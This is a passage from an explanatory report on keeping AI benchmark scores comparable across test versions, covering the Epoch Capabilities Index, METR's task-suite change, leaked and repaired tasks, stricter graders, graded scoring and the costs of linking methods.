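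The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this idea to dozens of benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. This has the same form as an IRT model, but it treats a whole benchmark as one item.

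For example, let α be 1 for two benchmarks, and let the older one have a difficulty of 0. Model X scores 88% on the older benchmark, so its capability is 2. X scores 27% on the newer benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. Model Z was tested only on the newer benchmark and scored 73%, so its capability is 4. The formula predicts that Z would score 98% on the older benchmark.

In practice, each benchmark has its own α, so one shared model isn't enough to place it on the scale. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting α to 1 and D to 0 for WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Epoch AI now counts 41 benchmarks in the index.

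Shared models are useful for linking two benchmarks only if they score well away from 0% and 100% on both. When α is 1, raising a score from 49% to 51% adds 0.08 to the estimated capability, but raising it from 97% to 99% adds 1.1, so a couple of faulty questions could shift the link between the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models did well on them.

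The index also depends on how its makers divide the data. If they split one benchmark into two similar halves, it would count about twice as much, although the results would be the same.

Errors in the scale matter most when researchers look for changes in the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues estimated that leading models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterward, just short of the doubling they counted as an acceleration. In simulations with steady progress, their method detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, so the estimated speedup is weak evidence by itself. Epoch AI found clear acceleration in several measures, but said its analysis was limited mainly by a shortage of benchmarks that span enough model releases.

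Linking through agents also fails if the shared agent changes. Suppose a developer improves the agent's scaffold between the two tests, raising its ability from 1.0 to 1.4. An evaluator who assumes the ability is still 1.0 will conclude that the new test is easier than it is and rate every new agent 0.4 too low. Many of the outside results in Epoch's data were produced with different scaffolds for different models, so some errors of this kind are likely.

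A model can also change while keeping its name. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which builds a similar scale from leaderboard records, counts a model as new when its name points to updated weights. It also treats a benchmark as a new version, even without an announced change, if more than half of the models scored at two consecutive dates have different scores and the median change is at least one percentage point.

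### METR's move to a new task suite

METR's time horizon is measured in minutes of human work, so it might seem to need no linking. But in January 2026, METR replaced version 1.0 of its suite with version 1.1, and the horizons of the same models changed. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It also moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute. These are the horizons in minutes:

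| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Older models had shorter horizons on the new suite and newer models had longer ones, so no single correction would make the two versions match. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, fitted a line to the logarithms of the horizons for seven models tested on both suites and got a slope of 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). So each doubling of the horizon on the old suite corresponds to about 1.21 doublings on the new one.

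This stretch makes progress look faster. METR's doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the two figures cover slightly different sets of models. Costa's slope alone would reduce 165 days to 137. The choice of tasks seems to affect the trend more than the errors in human times that ErnestScribbler examined.

Part of the stretch comes from the two GPT-4 models. Their horizons lie on the flat part of Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty curve, so the 57% fall may reflect only a slight difference in measured ability.

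The longer trend, which starts in 2019, kept its doubling time of 196 days. But METR had no new estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it combined their old estimates with new ones for later models. No data show whether Costa's slope also applies to those early models, but if it did, the doubling time would be about 162 days.

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Of the rest, some were no longer available, the earliest would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and others had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. METR tested o1-preview and an early GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old software, shortly before their developer withdrew them.

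For three models, METR ran every combination of old and new tasks with old and new software, which separates the two changes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, the new tasks raised the horizon by 23% with Vivaria and 53% with Inspect. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered it by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. The margins of error are much wider than these differences, but METR's conclusion that the software switch accounts for a relatively small share of the change looks reasonable, except perhaps for GPT-4o.

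### Leaked tasks, changing websites and changing graders

A task can become easier or harder without a new version of the benchmark. A leak makes it look easier, while a website that has changed or stopped working makes it look harder. Rerunning an old agent helps distinguish these causes. If the agent now fails a task it used to pass reliably, the task's environment has probably changed. If it does as well as before, but new agents do much better on that task than on others of similar difficulty, a leak is more likely.

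Repairs to a test also make scores hard to compare. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, some caused by changes in outside software since the release. Fixing them in version 2.1 raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points. The rank correlation between the versions was 0.958, so about 91% of pairs of agents would stay in the same order if scores roughly follow a bell curve. Readers can trust either version's ranking, but an old agent's 2.0 score and a new agent's 2.1 score could differ by 12 points even if the agents are equally capable.

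Developers may abandon a benchmark that has leaked badly into training data. The software company TinyFish reports that OpenAI found signs of contamination in every leading model on SWE-bench Verified and switched to the harder SWE-bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 80.9% on Verified and 45.9% on Pro. Part of that 35-point drop comes from the harder tasks, so it can't be used as a measure of contamination.

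Tasks with wrong answer keys can help detect leaks. A capable model should usually disagree with a wrong key, so a model that often agrees with it may have seen the key. Land and Bikel compared 114 models on multiple-choice questions and found one that matched 78% of the wrong keys, while similar models matched 38%. They caution that the model may instead have been tuned too closely to the benchmark. For agents, a grader that accepts only one arbitrary file name could serve the same purpose.

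Stricter graders lower all agents' scores. Dong and colleagues report that stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified rejected 17.7% of the median agent's previously accepted patches. At that rate, an agent that scored 78% would drop to about 64%. A new agent that scored 70% under the stronger tests could therefore be better than an old one that scored 78% under the original tests.

The effect on rankings is easier to exaggerate. ddkang's blog post *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that extra tests changed the leaderboard ranking for 24% of agents on SWE-bench Verified. Dong and colleagues found that stronger tests reversed the order of 8 of 18 pairs of neighboring agents on that leaderboard, but that deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many. Many of the agents that swapped places were probably effectively tied to begin with.

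### Graded scores instead of harder tests

Evaluators usually replace a test because it is saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best agents. METR's expanded suite was nearly saturated after about a month, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Dong and colleagues argue that much saturation comes from pass-or-fail scoring rather than from the tasks. A test may require a program to run faster than a certain limit, measure its speed, and then record only whether it met the limit. They propose keeping the speed:

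score = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

J is the measured quantity, J_base is a baseline result and J_ref is a strong reference result, such as an expert's. The score can't go below 0 or above 3, and work that fails the basic acceptance test gets 0.

If the reference program is twice as fast as the baseline, an agent that matches the reference scores 1. An agent that is four times as fast as the baseline scores 2, and one that is at least eight times as fast scores 3. A pass-or-fail test with the reference speed as its threshold would pass all three.

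Designers keep fixed, dated copies of the baseline and reference programs so that later versions of the test can use the same scale. Because computers get faster, evaluators rerun both programs on the machine used to test the agents and compare speeds only as ratios.

The best evidence comes from ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests that score solutions on quality. Its official score separates the top ten models into three groups that differ by more than chance. When Dong and colleagues instead counted a run as a pass if it beat the median human, all ten models were statistically tied. Their graded score separated the models into the same three groups again.

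Raising the bar to the level of the contest winner separated the later models into two groups, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 then scored zero on every task. A higher bar can distinguish the newest models but makes it impossible to compare most older ones. The experiment only raised the bar, whereas a real new version of the test would also add tasks and might keep some easier ones.

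Graded scores also reduced the number of reruns needed for linking. Dong and colleagues split ALE-Bench into an old half and a harder new half. Linking the halves by rerunning three reference agents came within 1 to 3 points of the accuracy of rerunning every old model.

Few agent tasks have such a quantity to record, however. Dong and colleagues found a suitable quantity in 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and in none of the 80 tasks they sampled from three other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. Graded scoring also didn't help where pass-or-fail scores still worked. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass-or-fail scoring produced four groups and graded scoring produced three.

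Graded scores are therefore a better first response than a harder version of the test for optimization work, but they help little with bug fixes and customer requests. They can also reward improvements that users don't need. On one task, every run by three models passed, but Claude Opus 5's typical solution ran 10.9 times as fast as the baseline, while the other two models' typical solutions ran 1.3 times as fast. The extra speed hardly matters if the program runs only once, though it is very useful if the program runs all day.

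### What each remedy costs

When designers do have to change the tasks, they can preserve comparisons in several ways:

| Remedy | Cost | What it preserves | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed anchor tasks | A few tasks per new agent | A link to agents that no longer exist | The anchors leak or their surroundings change |
| Both versions side by side | Up to twice the runs during the overlap | The old series and a direct comparison of versions | The old version is saturated |
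| Rerunning old agents | One run per old agent | A link and a check for drift | The model is gone or its scaffold no longer works |
| Regrading stored results | Little, if a program does the grading | Comparisons across graders | The task itself has changed |

Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* recommends reusing old results where possible, regrading them if necessary, and rerunning agents last, so that the cheapest options come first. Stored results also let evaluators correct their analysis later. METR did not have to test its models again when, in March 2026, it fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to a quarter.

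Sealed anchors are cheap to run but hard to keep secret, because an agent's model usually runs on a company's servers, which receive the task each time it is used. METR requires providers of open models to retain no data from its private tasks.

Running both versions of a test side by side is the best way to learn how a change affected scores, as METR's experiment with o3 illustrates. But it has to start before the old version saturates or old models become unavailable.

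The cost of rerunning agents depends on how many are needed to link the tests. At Ge and colleagues' prices, rerunning three agents on SWE-bench Verified would cost $1,050 to $1,500, while rerunning all 134 entries in the Stanford data would cost about $47,000 to $67,000. Three were enough for Dong and colleagues, but Costa calculates that with METR's seven shared models, a stretch in the scale's unit would have to be about 25% to be detected reliably, and that detecting a 10% stretch would take 31 models. The two results come from different tests, and Costa wanted to detect small changes in the unit, while Dong and colleagues wanted accurate scores, which are possible even with a small stretch.

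Choosing agents whose abilities are twice as spread out reduces the uncertainty in the stretch as much as using four times as many agents. Costa also recommends retesting a standard panel of open-weight models. Anyone can keep these models' files, so their developers can't withdraw them, but evaluators still have to preserve the scaffolds.

A benchmark can use both kinds of link, with perhaps 20 sealed anchors and three old agents. A leaked anchor makes new agents look too good, while an improved scaffold on a shared agent makes them look too bad. If the two links disagree by more than their margins of error, the designers know something has changed and can investigate before publishing a trend.

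### Linking profiles

Profiles can be linked too, but linking them takes more data. The simplest method is to link each ability separately, as Duolingo does for the two abilities its exam measures. This works because each question depends on only one ability. Epoch AI takes the same approach with its separate indices for different fields.

Each ability then needs its own anchors, so keeping the linking error at 0.13 for each of eight abilities would take 40 anchors instead of five. The benefit is that a leaked coding task would distort only the coding scale.

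Most agent tasks require several abilities at once, which makes linking harder. After an update, the statistical model may divide the same results into different abilities, so that "planning" in one version becomes a mixture of planning and memory in the next. The axes of Epoch's four-score extension shifted between runs of the analysis even without new tests. For eight abilities, a link that allows for such mixing must estimate 72 numbers, compared with 16 if each ability has only its own shift and stretch.

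Demand ratings avoid some of this because the levels are defined by written rubrics rather than by the agents tested. But a new rating model may apply the same rubric more strictly. Evaluators would need to have the old and new rating models rate the same sample of tasks, which would then serve as anchors.

To compare success rates by task type, evaluators can run the same reference agent on every version of the test and report each new agent's lead over it on each type. The comparison is clearest in log-odds, because a lead in percentage points shrinks when the tasks become very easy or very hard. Evaluators need to run the reference agent on many tasks of each type, because luck in its results affects every comparison.
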